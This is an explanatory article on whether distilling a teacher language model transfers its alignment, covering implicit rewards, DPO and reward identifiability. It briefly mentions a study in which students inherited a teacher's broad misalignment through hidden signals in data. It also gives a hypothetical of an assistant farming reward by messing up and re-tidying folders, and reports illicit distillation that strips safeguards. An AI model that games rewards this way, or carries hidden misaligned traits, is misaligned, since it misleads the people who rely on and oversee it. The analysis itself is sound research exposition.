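# Does copying a stronger model's implicit values transfer alignment or only its surface behaviour?

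## What would it mean to copy a model's values and not just its behaviour?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to get a small, cheap model with much of the ability of a large, expensive one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as routine for leading laboratories to distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers. In the same announcement, Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of distilling its Claude models without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

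Besides giving a teacher model its abilities, a developer trains it before release to refuse help with weapons, to be honest, to take care with a user's property, and more generally to pursue what its developers and users intend, which is roughly what researchers mean by alignment. It is unclear how much of this a student acquires along with the abilities. Anthropic, which has an interest in stopping illicit copying of Claude, thinks the copies are unlikely to keep its safeguards. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) likewise says that such copying takes the capabilities without building safeguards to match.

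Some researchers hope to improve on copying a teacher model's outputs. They argue that a language model's probabilities contain a score for how good each possible next step is, and that a student trained on this score would learn what the teacher's behaviour is meant to achieve.

### How a student learns from a teacher

The simplest form of distillation uses only the teacher's text, so it doesn't require access to the teacher's inner workings. The teacher answers many prompts, and the student learns to predict those answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

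A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities has a richer signal. At every position a language model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and only one token ends up in the text. Suppose a teacher is about to answer a request to tidy a folder, and puts 70% on "Shall", 25% on "Before" and 1% on "Deleting". A student that trains on text sees whichever word came up. A student that trains on token probabilities sees all three numbers. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the quantity that the student minimises, at a point $c$ in the text, as

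$$-\sum_a q(a \mid c)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid c) \;=\; H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

where $q$ is the teacher's distribution over next tokens $a$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the student's. The entropy $H(q)$ measures how spread out the teacher's distribution is, and nothing the student does can change it. All the learning therefore happens in the KL divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's and is zero when the two agree.

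In both of these methods the student usually trains on text the teacher wrote, but afterwards has to continue from its own text. An early mistake can put it in a context that never came up in the teacher's text. Song and Zheng cite a result from imitation learning that a learner with a small error rate $\epsilon$ in the situations an expert visits can, in the worst case, fall behind the expert by an amount that grows with $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps. On-policy distillation addresses this problem by training the student on text it generates itself. The teacher only scores the student's tokens, based on how likely the teacher would have been to choose each one at that point.

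Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains the difference through chess. Training on a teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, whose games reach positions a novice rarely will. On-policy distillation is like having someone grade each of your own moves. It can also take much less processor time than reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the Qwen team, whose student model started at 55% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 processor hours, and on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

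Those gains are in mathematics, so they don't show that alignment transfers. Imitation has a known weakness even for ability. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a student trained on a teacher's text can pick up its style and confident tone without its accuracy. The worry about alignment is similar, that a student might learn to sound careful without being careful.

### Policy, reward and value

The proposal to copy more than a model's outputs borrows its terms from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives scores and adjusts to get higher scores. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Ko and colleagues, 2025) applies these terms to text. The state is everything written so far, and an action is the next token. The policy is the set of probabilities the model gives to the possible actions in each state. The reward function assigns a number to each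 action in each state and represents what the system is trying to achieve.

Suppose an assistant is freeing up disk space for a user and finds an old file, which it can either delete at once or ask about first. It earns 1 point for finishing the clean-up, loses 10 for destroying a file the user still needs, and loses 0.1 for interrupting the user. If the user still needs one such file in twenty, deleting at once earns 1 − 10/20 = 0.5 points on average, and asking first earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. These averages are Q-values, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The value of the state itself, $V(s)$, is the expected total reward before the choice, so it averages the Q-values according to how often the policy picks each action.

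An assistant that always took the better action would always ask. But language models choose with some randomness, and the theory mostly assumes a soft-optimal policy, which picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\beta)$, where the temperature $\beta$ sets the amount of randomness. At $\beta = 0.1$, a soft-optimal assistant asks about 98% of the time and $V$ is about 0.89. At $\beta = 1$, it asks 60% of the time, although the reward is the same.

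*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) points out that Q-values, unlike reward functions, depend on how the environment works. If the computer gets a recycle bin that keeps deleted files for a month, deleting at once can no longer destroy anything the user needs. The Q-value of deleting at once then rises from 0.5 to 1, above that of asking, although the reward function hasn't changed. A student with a perfect copy of the old Q-values would still ask.

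### What "values" can mean

In the mathematical sense, a value is a forecast of future score. This sense has nothing to do with ethics, and chess programs have value functions too.

Much of the recent work on distillation instead concerns the implicit reward, a reward function computed from a model's probabilities. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computes it as the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability for a token to a reference policy's probability for the same token. The reference policy is typically the student before training. If the reference asks before deleting 50% of the time and the teacher asks 98% of the time, asking scores log(0.98/0.5), or about 0.67, and deleting without asking scores log(0.02/0.5), or about −3.2. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) omits the reference and uses the log of the teacher's probability as the reward.

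One can compute such a score for any teacher. Yang and colleagues observe that the teacher need not have come from the reference policy by reinforcement learning, and that the two can even differ in size. So being able to compute an implicit reward is no evidence that the model is aiming at anything. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that the teacher would endorse the token. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a small model treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher, which can solve the problem, heavily penalises the words where the reasoning goes wrong. It doesn't penalise the final answer, which is also wrong, because that is the answer it would predict after that reasoning.

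"Values" can also have its ordinary meaning, as when we say a colleague has good values. For a model, these are its dispositions, meaning stable tendencies in how it decides, and the reasons it acts on. An assistant that asks before deleting something because the user might need it would probably take similar care over a bank transfer.

Much of the confusion about this subject comes from switching between these meanings. A method that transfers a value function transfers values in the technical sense, but readers can easily mistake this for a claim about character. Kwon and colleagues, for instance, use the teacher's $V$ as a proxy for its internal reward model and measure the students on benchmarks of answer quality and general ability. Those benchmarks are a reasonable way to test a training method, but they don't show what the students would do with somebody's files.

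### When alignment has transferred

A test of whether alignment has transferred has to use situations where following the teacher's aims and copying its habits would lead to different actions. If the student does what the aims require, alignment has transferred. When both would lead to the same action, taking that action is only weak evidence of transfer. The informative cases are therefore mostly off-distribution, meaning unlike the student's training data.

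Suppose the teacher in the training data asks before every delete command. A new task then requires saving a report under the name of an existing one, which erases the old contents without a delete command. A student that has learned only the habit saves the report without asking, while one that has learned the aim behind it asks first. If the user has instead named a file and confirmed that it should be deleted, the first student asks again and the second deletes it. A student that had only become more cautious would pass the overwriting case and fail the deletion case, so a fair test needs both.

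Swamy and colleagues give a simple example in which copying an expert's behaviour can fail to achieve the expert's goal. A learner moves along a grid of three rows, and at each step it can go up a row, go down a row or stay in its row. The goal is to keep out of the bottom row, and the expert always stays in the middle. Suppose the learner tends to slip down a row on its second step and stays in its row after that. If it copies the expert on the first step, a slip puts it in the bottom row for the rest of the run. If it first moves up, which the expert never does, the same slip only returns it to the middle. The example applies fairly well to distillation, because a student is usually weaker than its teacher, and the teacher's aims may require a weaker model to do something the teacher never does.

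Researchers have long hoped that learning an expert's goals would generalise better than copying its behaviour. MacGlashan and Littman, in *Between Imitation and Intention Learning*, distinguish copying an expert's actions from learning the intention behind them and planning from it. The second approach works better in novel states but can take far more computation. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that a reward function transfers more readily than a policy because even slight changes in the environment affect a policy. Swamy and colleagues quote Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who in 2000 called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Ng and Russell described this as a presupposition of the field, not a theorem.

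The test is harder to apply to language models than to a grid, because nobody has a list of the teacher's aims. Experimenters have to use a substitute, such as the developer's written specification or a disposition they deliberately trained into the teacher. They can also look at what the teacher does in the new situation, though it may have brittle habits of its own.

A student that passes the test may also still behave badly, because the test measures how closely the student's aims match its teacher's, and the teacher itself may be badly aligned.

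### Where researchers disagree

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu et al., 2025) makes the most direct case for transferring aims. It computes a reward for every token from the teacher's raw next-token scores, without training a separate reward model, and proposes to train the student on that reward by reinforcement learning. The student would generate its own text and learn to produce whatever the reward favours. The paper argues that this would let the student optimise the teacher's "underlying principles and judgment", whereas ordinary distillation forces it to mimic the teacher's outputs.

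That phrase equates an implicit reward with values in the ordinary sense, which needs evidence. The paper's reinforcement learning experiment does not provide it, because a mathematics model trains on its own reward, with no separate student. Li and colleagues also warn that a model trained on its own scores may amplify its biases. A student trained on a teacher's scores presumably runs a similar risk with the teacher's biases.

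Results on the ambiguity of rewards give reason to doubt that aims can be inferred from behaviour at all. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which also praised the reward function as transferable, identified a key difficulty: a large set of reward functions can make the same observed behaviour optimal. On the three-row grid, the expert's path fits the goals "stay in the middle" and "keep out of the bottom row" equally well, but only the second would ever lead a learner to move up.

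Experiments on hidden traits also challenge the proposal, since they suggest that plain imitation already copies more than surface behaviour. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found that students trained only on filtered sequences of numbers took on a teacher's traits, including broad misalignment, provided that the two had the same or closely matched base models. Under that condition, a student can acquire some of a teacher's dispositions without anyone extracting a reward.

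## How can a reward or value function be read out of a language model?

Language models don't output a reward, so a developer who wants to train a student on a teacher's reward, as Li and colleagues propose, first has to compute it. A model produces a raw score, called a logit, for each possible token, and the softmax function converts these logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Researchers derive a reward from these numbers in two main ways, both of which treat writing as a series of decisions. One uses a single model's logits, and the other compares a model's probabilities with those of a reference policy.

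### Writing as a decision process

If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, the transition to the next state is just concatenation. For example, adding "file" to "Delete the" always produces "Delete the file". The process stops when the model picks a special token that ends the reply. Because the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next state, we can work backwards from scores to rewards without knowing anything about the outside world. This only holds within a single reply, because when an assistant runs a command and reads the result, the next state also depends on the computer.

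*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes rewards by how often they are given. An outcome reward scores the finished reply, a step reward scores each stage of a solution, and a token-level reward scores every token. People who compare replies usually judge each one as a whole, which doesn't show where a bad reply went wrong. A reward computed from logits is token-level, so in principle it could show where the error occurred.

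With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, and each is a separate state. Changing one word produces a different state, probably one that isn't in any reward model's training data. Pan and colleagues think this helps explain why reward scores can change a lot when someone rewords a reply slightly.

### Logits as Q-values

A language model samples each token with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{logit}/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the sampling temperature. A soft-optimal policy chooses actions by the same formula, with Q-values in place of logits, so one can treat the logits as the Q-values of an agent with an unknown reward and solve for that reward.

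The value of a state follows from the Q-values of the actions available there:

$$V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

This "soft" value is the average Q-value under the policy plus a bonus for randomness, which the theory of soft-optimal policies counts as worth something in itself. With this definition, the softmax formula becomes $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\alpha\big)$. Taking logs and rearranging gives

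$$Q(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s)$$

A Q-value must also equal the immediate reward plus the value of the next state $s'$, a condition known as the Bellman equation: $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')$. Combining the two expressions for $Q$ gives the reward:

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s')$$

This is what Li and colleagues call the endogenous reward. Over a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, most of it cancels. Each state's value enters once with a minus sign, as the state that a token leads to, and once with a plus sign, as the state where the model picks the next token. Only the value of the prompt survives, because a finished reply has no future reward and so a value of zero:

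$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

$V(x)$ is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so ranking replies by total endogenous reward gives the same order as ranking them by how likely the model was to write them.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, prove that rewards and optimal Q-values correspond one to one in this setting, so every language model is soft-optimal for some reward. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, derive the same correspondence from the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a text into one factor per token. They note that rewards are easy to compute from logits, for all positions at once, but that computing logits from rewards requires working backwards from the end of every possible reply, because the right logit for a token depends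 on everything that could follow it. They take this as a reason why a model that only predicts the next token can still plan ahead.

The correspondence holds for any set of logits, including those of an untrained network. Li and colleagues have a further argument for taking the logits of a trained model seriously. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which an expert's demonstrations score well compared with what a soft-optimal agent could expect to earn. Li and colleagues rewrite that objective in terms of Q-values and find that it becomes a sum of terms of the form

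$$Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\alpha\big)$$

Each term is $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$, and next-token training maximises the sum of these terms. A model that predicts its training text as well as possible has therefore also solved an inverse reinforcement learning problem. The expert in that problem is whoever wrote the text, which for a model that has only been pre-trained means everyone whose writing went into the data.

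### A worked example

Suppose a toy model answers a request to free up disk space in exactly two words. The first word is "Ask" or "Delete". "Ask" is followed by "first" or "later", and "Delete" is followed by "now" or "later". In this example, $\alpha = 1$. The last column of the table shows the rewards after adding 5 to both logits that follow "Ask".

| Token | Logit | Probability | Reward | Reward after the change |
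|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask" | 2 | 88% | 0.69 | −4.31 |
| "Delete" | 0 | 12% | −1.19 | −1.19 |
| "first", after "Ask" | 1 | 73% | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| "later", after "Ask" | 0 | 27% | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| "now", after "Delete" | 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "later", after "Delete" | 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Before the change, the value of the prompt is $\log(e^2 + e^0) = 2.13$, and the value after "Ask" is $\log(e^1 + e^0) = 1.31$. The reward for "Ask" is its logit minus the value of the state it leads to, 2 − 1.31 = 0.69. The second word ends the reply, so its reward is its logit, 1. The total reward for "Ask first" is therefore 0.69 + 1 = 1.69. The other route gives the same total. The model writes "Ask first" with probability 0.88 × 0.73 = 0.64, and adding the log of that, −0.44, to the prompt's value of 2.13 gives 1.69.

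### What the probabilities leave open

Adding 5 to both logits after "Ask" multiplies both exponentials by the same factor, which the softmax divides out. The model still picks "first" 73% of the time, and every other probability stays the same. But the value of the state after "Ask" rises by 5, so the reward for "Ask" drops from 0.69 to −4.31, well below the reward for "Delete". The reward for "first" rises by 5, so the total reward for "Ask first" is still 1.69.

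A student rewarded only for its first word would learn to ask if the reward came from the original logits and to delete if it came from the changed ones, although the two teachers behave identically. Training on probabilities can't determine which set of logits a model ends up with, because adding the same constant to every logit in a state doesn't change the probabilities or the loss. It does change $V$ and the per-token rewards. The total reward for a whole reply is safer to use, because a constant added partway through the reply cancels, and one added at the prompt shifts the total equally for every reply to that prompt.

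Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge this free parameter in *From r to Q* and say it means the sequence of values may not be smooth. Their one-to-one correspondence still holds because it is between rewards and logits. Many different sets of logits give the same behaviour.

One way to remove the ambiguity is to subtract $V(s)$ from all the logits in each state. Every value is then zero, and the reward is the log-probability of the token. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that this log-probability is a valid reward for the observed behaviour, and that the true reward differs from it only by the change in some function of the state (potential-based shaping). This method chooses one reward by convention and does not identify the true one.

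Training can also give the constants a meaning. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) uses the spare degree of freedom to define an energy function, a score for how well a text fits together. *ShiQ* (2025) trains the logits with a loss whose minimum satisfies the Bellman equation, but it needs a reward to start from. Neither method helps a developer whose teacher has had only ordinary training.

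In practice, the constants that set the level of the logits may carry some information. *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* computes energies from a model's logits and reports that mismatches between consecutive steps correlate with factual errors. However, indicating a likely error is very different from predicting reward.

### Comparing a model with its reference

The second way to compute a reward comes from how developers train models on human preferences. They usually reward the model for good replies and penalise it for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model as it was before this stage. The training maximises

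$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy for this objective takes the reference's probability for each reply and multiplies it by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

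$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing by the reference's probability and taking logs gives

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

If training has reached its optimum, the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a response is the reward divided by $\beta$, minus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

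The assistant earned 0.9 points on average for asking before it deleted a file, and 0.5 for deleting at once. If these averages are the rewards for two possible replies, the reference model picks each reply half the time, and $\beta = 0.1$, then the trained model asks 98.2% of the time. Multiplying the log-ratios by $\beta$ gives 0.07 for asking and −0.33 for deleting. These values differ from the original rewards, but the gap between them is still 0.4. Someone who didn't know $\beta$ could recover only the order of the two replies and the gap between their rewards up to an unknown scale.

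Reward differences between replies are enough to learn from human comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of such judgements, the chance that a person prefers one reply to another depends only on this difference, so the prompt constant cancels out. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used this to simplify training. Its method, DPO, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model until its log-ratios predict people's choices. The paper also shows that log-ratios can represent any reward consistent with the Bradley-Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt. After DPO, the language model contains the reward that training fitted to human choices, hence the term "implicit reward".

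*From r to Q* works out the same quantity for single tokens:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

The free constants in the logits don't matter here, because the left side uses only probabilities. But the right side combines the reward with the change in value, and the ratio alone isn't enough to separate them. If people judge only finished replies, the reward is zero for every token but the last, and the log-ratio for each earlier token measures how much that token raised or lowered the value.

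The log-ratio and the endogenous reward can disagree about which reply is better. Blondel and colleagues point out that a model trained with a KL penalty is also optimal for the sum of the reward and the reference's log-probability, without any penalty. The endogenous reward includes both terms. Suppose a stock phrase has a 1% chance under the reference and training did nothing to encourage it, while a more careful reply has a 0.01% chance and a reward worth 3 after dividing by $\beta$. The log-ratio favours the careful reply by 3, but the endogenous reward is higher for the stock phrase (−4.6, against −6.2 for the careful reply) because the phrase was much more likely under the reference.

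The log-ratio therefore looks more promising for transferring alignment, provided the reference is the teacher before its alignment training. Outside developers rarely have that earlier model. If they use the untrained student as the reference instead, as is typical in distillation, the ratio also includes every other difference between teacher and student, such as knowledge and style.

### How well the endogenous reward ranks replies

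Li and colleagues' Theorem 1 says when the endogenous reward can stand in for the true one. It assumes that the expert behind the training text is soft-optimal for some true reward. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest gap between the model's log-probability and the expert's for any token in any state, and let $H$ be the length of a reply. Then for any two replies to the same prompt, the two rewards give preference probabilities that differ by at most

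$$\frac{\alpha H \varepsilon}{2}$$

In the proof, the prompt constants cancel, so the comparison depends only on log-probabilities, where the error is at most $\varepsilon$ per token. The Bradley-Terry formula then shrinks the error because its slope never exceeds one quarter.

The guarantee is weak for replies of realistic length. Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative for a 500-token reply with $\alpha = 1$ only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.004. The model would have to match the expert's probability for every token to within about 0.4%, including tokens the expert almost never uses. The theorem also doesn't require the expert's "true reward" to be good, or even to resemble what the writers wanted, because any pattern of writing is soft-optimal for some reward.

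RM-Bench tests whether a reward model scores the better of two replies higher. Li and colleagues computed the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with no further training, and it picked the better reply 70.2% of the time on average. The best of the four trained reward models they list, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 70.1%. Asking the same Qwen model to judge the replies in words gave 64.6% with the best of three methods.

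The scores behind this average varied widely by subject. The endogenous reward scored 84.7% on chat, against 71.2% for the best trained model, and 91.2% on safety, where Skywork reached 95.7%. It scored 56.7% on mathematics, 53.2% on code, and 49.4% on the pairs that the benchmark grades as hard, which is about the same as guessing. The safety score is encouraging for transferring safe behaviour, but the model had already gone through instruction training, which may have given it a preference for safe replies. The result therefore doesn't show that every model trained to predict text has this preference, as the paper's broader claim would imply.

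Theorem 1 also doesn't cover the RM-Bench score. A plain sum of endogenous rewards ranks replies by probability, so it tends to favour short replies, because every extra token lowers a reply's probability. Li and colleagues instead gave each token a weight that started at 1, shrank by 7% per token and stopped falling at 0.03, which it reaches after about 50 tokens. Their stated reason is that earlier tokens influence later ones. With unequal weights, the values no longer cancel. In the toy example, the weighted score of "Ask first" is 1.62 with the original logits and 1.27 after the change that left behaviour untouched. The RM-Bench score therefore depends partly on constants that training never fixed.

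Another of their experiments shows how much the reward depends on the prompt. They gave the model instructions for one of four fields and tested it on people's preferences in each. The model agreed with 76.9% of academic preferences when given the academic instructions, but only 32.0% when given the instructions for literature and art. Li and colleagues present this as a useful kind of control, which it is for a general-purpose judge. But it also means that a teacher has no single reward to extract, so a developer who wants to copy its values has to choose the instructions under which to compute the reward.

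Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, object that the endogenous reward measures how likely a reasoning step is but not whether it's sound, which would fit the weak results on mathematics. Their method samples several solutions, keeps those that pass a final check, and rewards the model for staying close to the consensus among them. They report reasoning accuracy 8.5% to 14.2% better than with standard endogenous rewards. In their final formula, the values cancel, leaving each token's log-probability plus the correction for consensus.

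### Sensitivity to wording

If a reward captures the purpose of a teacher's behaviour, it should give similar scores to two replies that mean the same thing. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this for rewards based on log-ratios. They trained pairs of reward models from the same language model, using the same preferences and loss. The implicit model used the log-ratio as its score. The explicit model added a small layer that converts the network's internal representation of the whole reply into a score.

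In the simplest experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four replies that agreed, which the training data marked as better, and four that disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these replies perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the replies, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly, averaged over four language models. Guessing would have got about half right, so the implicit models had learned nearly the opposite of the intended preference for these paraphrases.

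The explanation is that tokens compete for probability. Training an implicit reward model to prefer "Yes, I agree" makes those exact tokens more likely and other words that would fit in the same place less likely. Razin and colleagues derive how one training step changes the score of a different reply. For an explicit model, the change depends on how similar the internal representations of the two replies are. For an implicit model, a coefficient also multiplies this similarity. The coefficient is positive where the tokens match and can be negative where they differ, especially if each token would have been likely in the other's place. Paraphrases have similar representations but different tokens, so their scores can move in the wrong direction. The derivation assumes that training leaves the internal representations fixed, but the experiments showed the same effect without fixing them.

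Razin and colleagues also tested whether implicit reward models do worse because they must learn to write good replies as well as recognise them. They trained implicit and explicit models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model recognised 99.3% of unseen cases and the explicit one 98.0%, although the implicit model couldn't produce a single correct route. Implicit models still did worse than explicit ones when the reference policy was removed from the score, so the problem probably isn't specific to log-ratios.

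The contrast was smaller and less one-sided with larger datasets and six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the table, "new wording" means paraphrases and translations for the models trained on chat, and a different set of mathematics problems for the models trained on mathematics.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar replies | 75.2% | 64.6% |
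| General chat | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | New subject (mathematics, code) | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar replies | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | New subject (chat, code) | 50.5% | 51.7% |

These results apply only indirectly to the endogenous reward, which involves no training on preferences. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the model trained with DPO scored lowest among the trained reward models, at 63.8%, which fits Razin and colleagues' account. The endogenous reward also depends on exact wording, because a model that could express a thought in twenty ways has to divide its probability among them. This complicates the proposal to transfer aims, since a student trained on such a reward may still be learning the teacher's phrasing.

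On new subjects, however, implicit reward models did better than explicit ones. When trained on chat, they did ten percentage points better on mathematics and code, so the log-ratio must capture something that carries over to unfamiliar material. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

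## How much does behaviour reveal about the reward behind it?

A language model's probabilities don't uniquely determine its reward. A similar problem arises whenever someone infers a reward from behaviour, including that of a robot or a person. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have worked out fairly exactly which rewards an observer can't tell apart and what further evidence would distinguish them.

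### Bonuses that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Developers often add bonuses to a reward so that a system learns faster, and a careless bonus can change what it learns to do. Suppose an assistant earns an extra point each time a folder goes from untidy to tidy, and loses nothing when the folder becomes untidy again. It can then earn points for ever by scattering files and gathering them up. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified the bonuses that avoid this. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add the change in potential to the reward for each step:

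$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much value a reward loses by arriving one step later. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a point on the next step is worth 0.9 points now. Potential-based shaping assigns each state a number, called its potential, and rewards the assistant for moving to states with higher potential. If a tidy folder has a potential of 1 and an untidy one has 0, then with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$) the assistant gains a point for tidying the folder and loses a point for messing it up, so repeatedly doing both earns nothing overall.

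Shaping is harmless because the added terms cancel over a whole run. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Only the starting state has no arrival to match its departure:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

(In tasks that end, the potential must be zero in the final state for this to work.) The same sum can start from any state, so the Q-value of every action in a state $s$ falls by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$. The best action therefore stays the best, and a soft-optimal agent keeps the same probabilities, because the softmax cancels any term that all the actions share. This holds in every environment, since the argument doesn't depend on how the environment works.

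The second half of the theorem is that no other bonus has this guarantee. If a bonus doesn't come from a potential, it can add up to different amounts along two routes between the same states, say 3 on one and 1 on the other. We can then build an environment where the agent has to choose between these routes, with an original reward that makes the second route better by 1. Adding the bonus makes the first route better by 1, which reverses the choice. Apart from shaping, the only change that is safe in every environment is multiplying the whole reward by a positive number.

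### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

An observer usually sees an agent in one environment, where more reward functions fit its behaviour than shaping alone accounts for. All the reward functions that produce the same behaviour in a given setting form a reward equivalence class.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how large the class is by counting. With three states and two actions in each, a reward that depends on state and action consists of six numbers. The policy supplies only three, because the two probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves three free numbers, one per state. Cao and colleagues prove that these free numbers are the values of the states, and that an observer can choose them arbitrarily. For any function $v$, the reward

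$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\big]$$

makes the observed policy soft-optimal and has $v$ as its value function. Even perfect knowledge of the policy gives no direct information about $v$.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterise the class exactly for three models of how an agent turns a reward into behaviour. They let the reward depend on the next state as well, which adds another kind of ambiguity. Suppose a command succeeds half the time. A reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as a reward of 1 either way, so the agent behaves identically under both. Skalse and Abate call a change that preserves these averages S′-redistribution, which includes any change to the reward for an outcome that never happens.

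| Model of the agent | How it chooses | Rewards that give the same policy |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, where $Q$ assumes perfect choices afterwards | Those that differ by shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Maximum causal entropy | The same formula, but $Q$ allows for the agent's own later randomness and counts it as worth something | Those that differ by shaping and S′-redistribution |
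| Optimal | Only the best actions | Those that make the same actions best |

The maximum causal entropy model is the soft-optimal policy of the language-model theory. Far more reward functions are consistent with the behaviour of an optimal agent than with that of a soft-optimal one. We can construct one for an optimal agent by choosing any value for each state, giving the best actions exactly the reward that makes those values consistent, and giving every other action any lower reward. If an optimal teacher always asks before deleting a file, we learn that asking is better, but not whether it's better by 0.4 points or by 400. If the teacher is soft-optimal and we know its temperature, we can infer the gap from how often it deletes a file without asking.

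For the two noisy models, Skalse and Abate don't consider the ambiguity a problem as long as the environment stays the same, because every reward in the class ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true reward. Except in marginal cases, an optimal agent's behaviour determines only which policies rank highest. This is a serious limitation for distillation, because a student too weak to match its teacher has to choose among suboptimal policies, and the teacher's behaviour wouldn't show which of them the teacher's reward favours.

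### What goes wrong when the environment changes

Suppose an assistant on screen S can press "ask", which leads to screen A, or "proceed", which leads to screen B. Reward 1 gives 2 points for leaving A and 1 point for leaving B. Reward 2 gives 2 points for pressing "ask" at S, 1 point for pressing "proceed", and nothing later. Without discounting, "ask" earns 2 points and "proceed" earns 1 under both rewards, so an assistant maximising either one presses "ask". The two rewards differ only by shaping, since a potential of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 everywhere else turns reward 1 into reward 2.

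Now a software update swaps the destinations, so that "ask" leads to B and "proceed" leads to A. Under reward 1, the assistant switches to "proceed" because A is still the better screen to pass through, while under reward 2 it still chooses "ask".

| Points for "ask" and "proceed" | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Reward 2, stored for each button | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
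| Reward 1 with its shaping recomputed | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |

This doesn't contradict the shaping theorem. Reward 2 included the potential of A as a bonus for pressing "ask", because "ask" used to lead to A, and the bonus didn't change when "ask" began leading to B. If we recompute the shaping from the new next state, "ask" earns the potential of B, which is 1, and "proceed" earns 2, so the shaped reward agrees with reward 1 again. Skalse and Abate point out more generally that the equivalence between a reward stored per state and action and one that depends on the next state holds only for one particular set of transitions.

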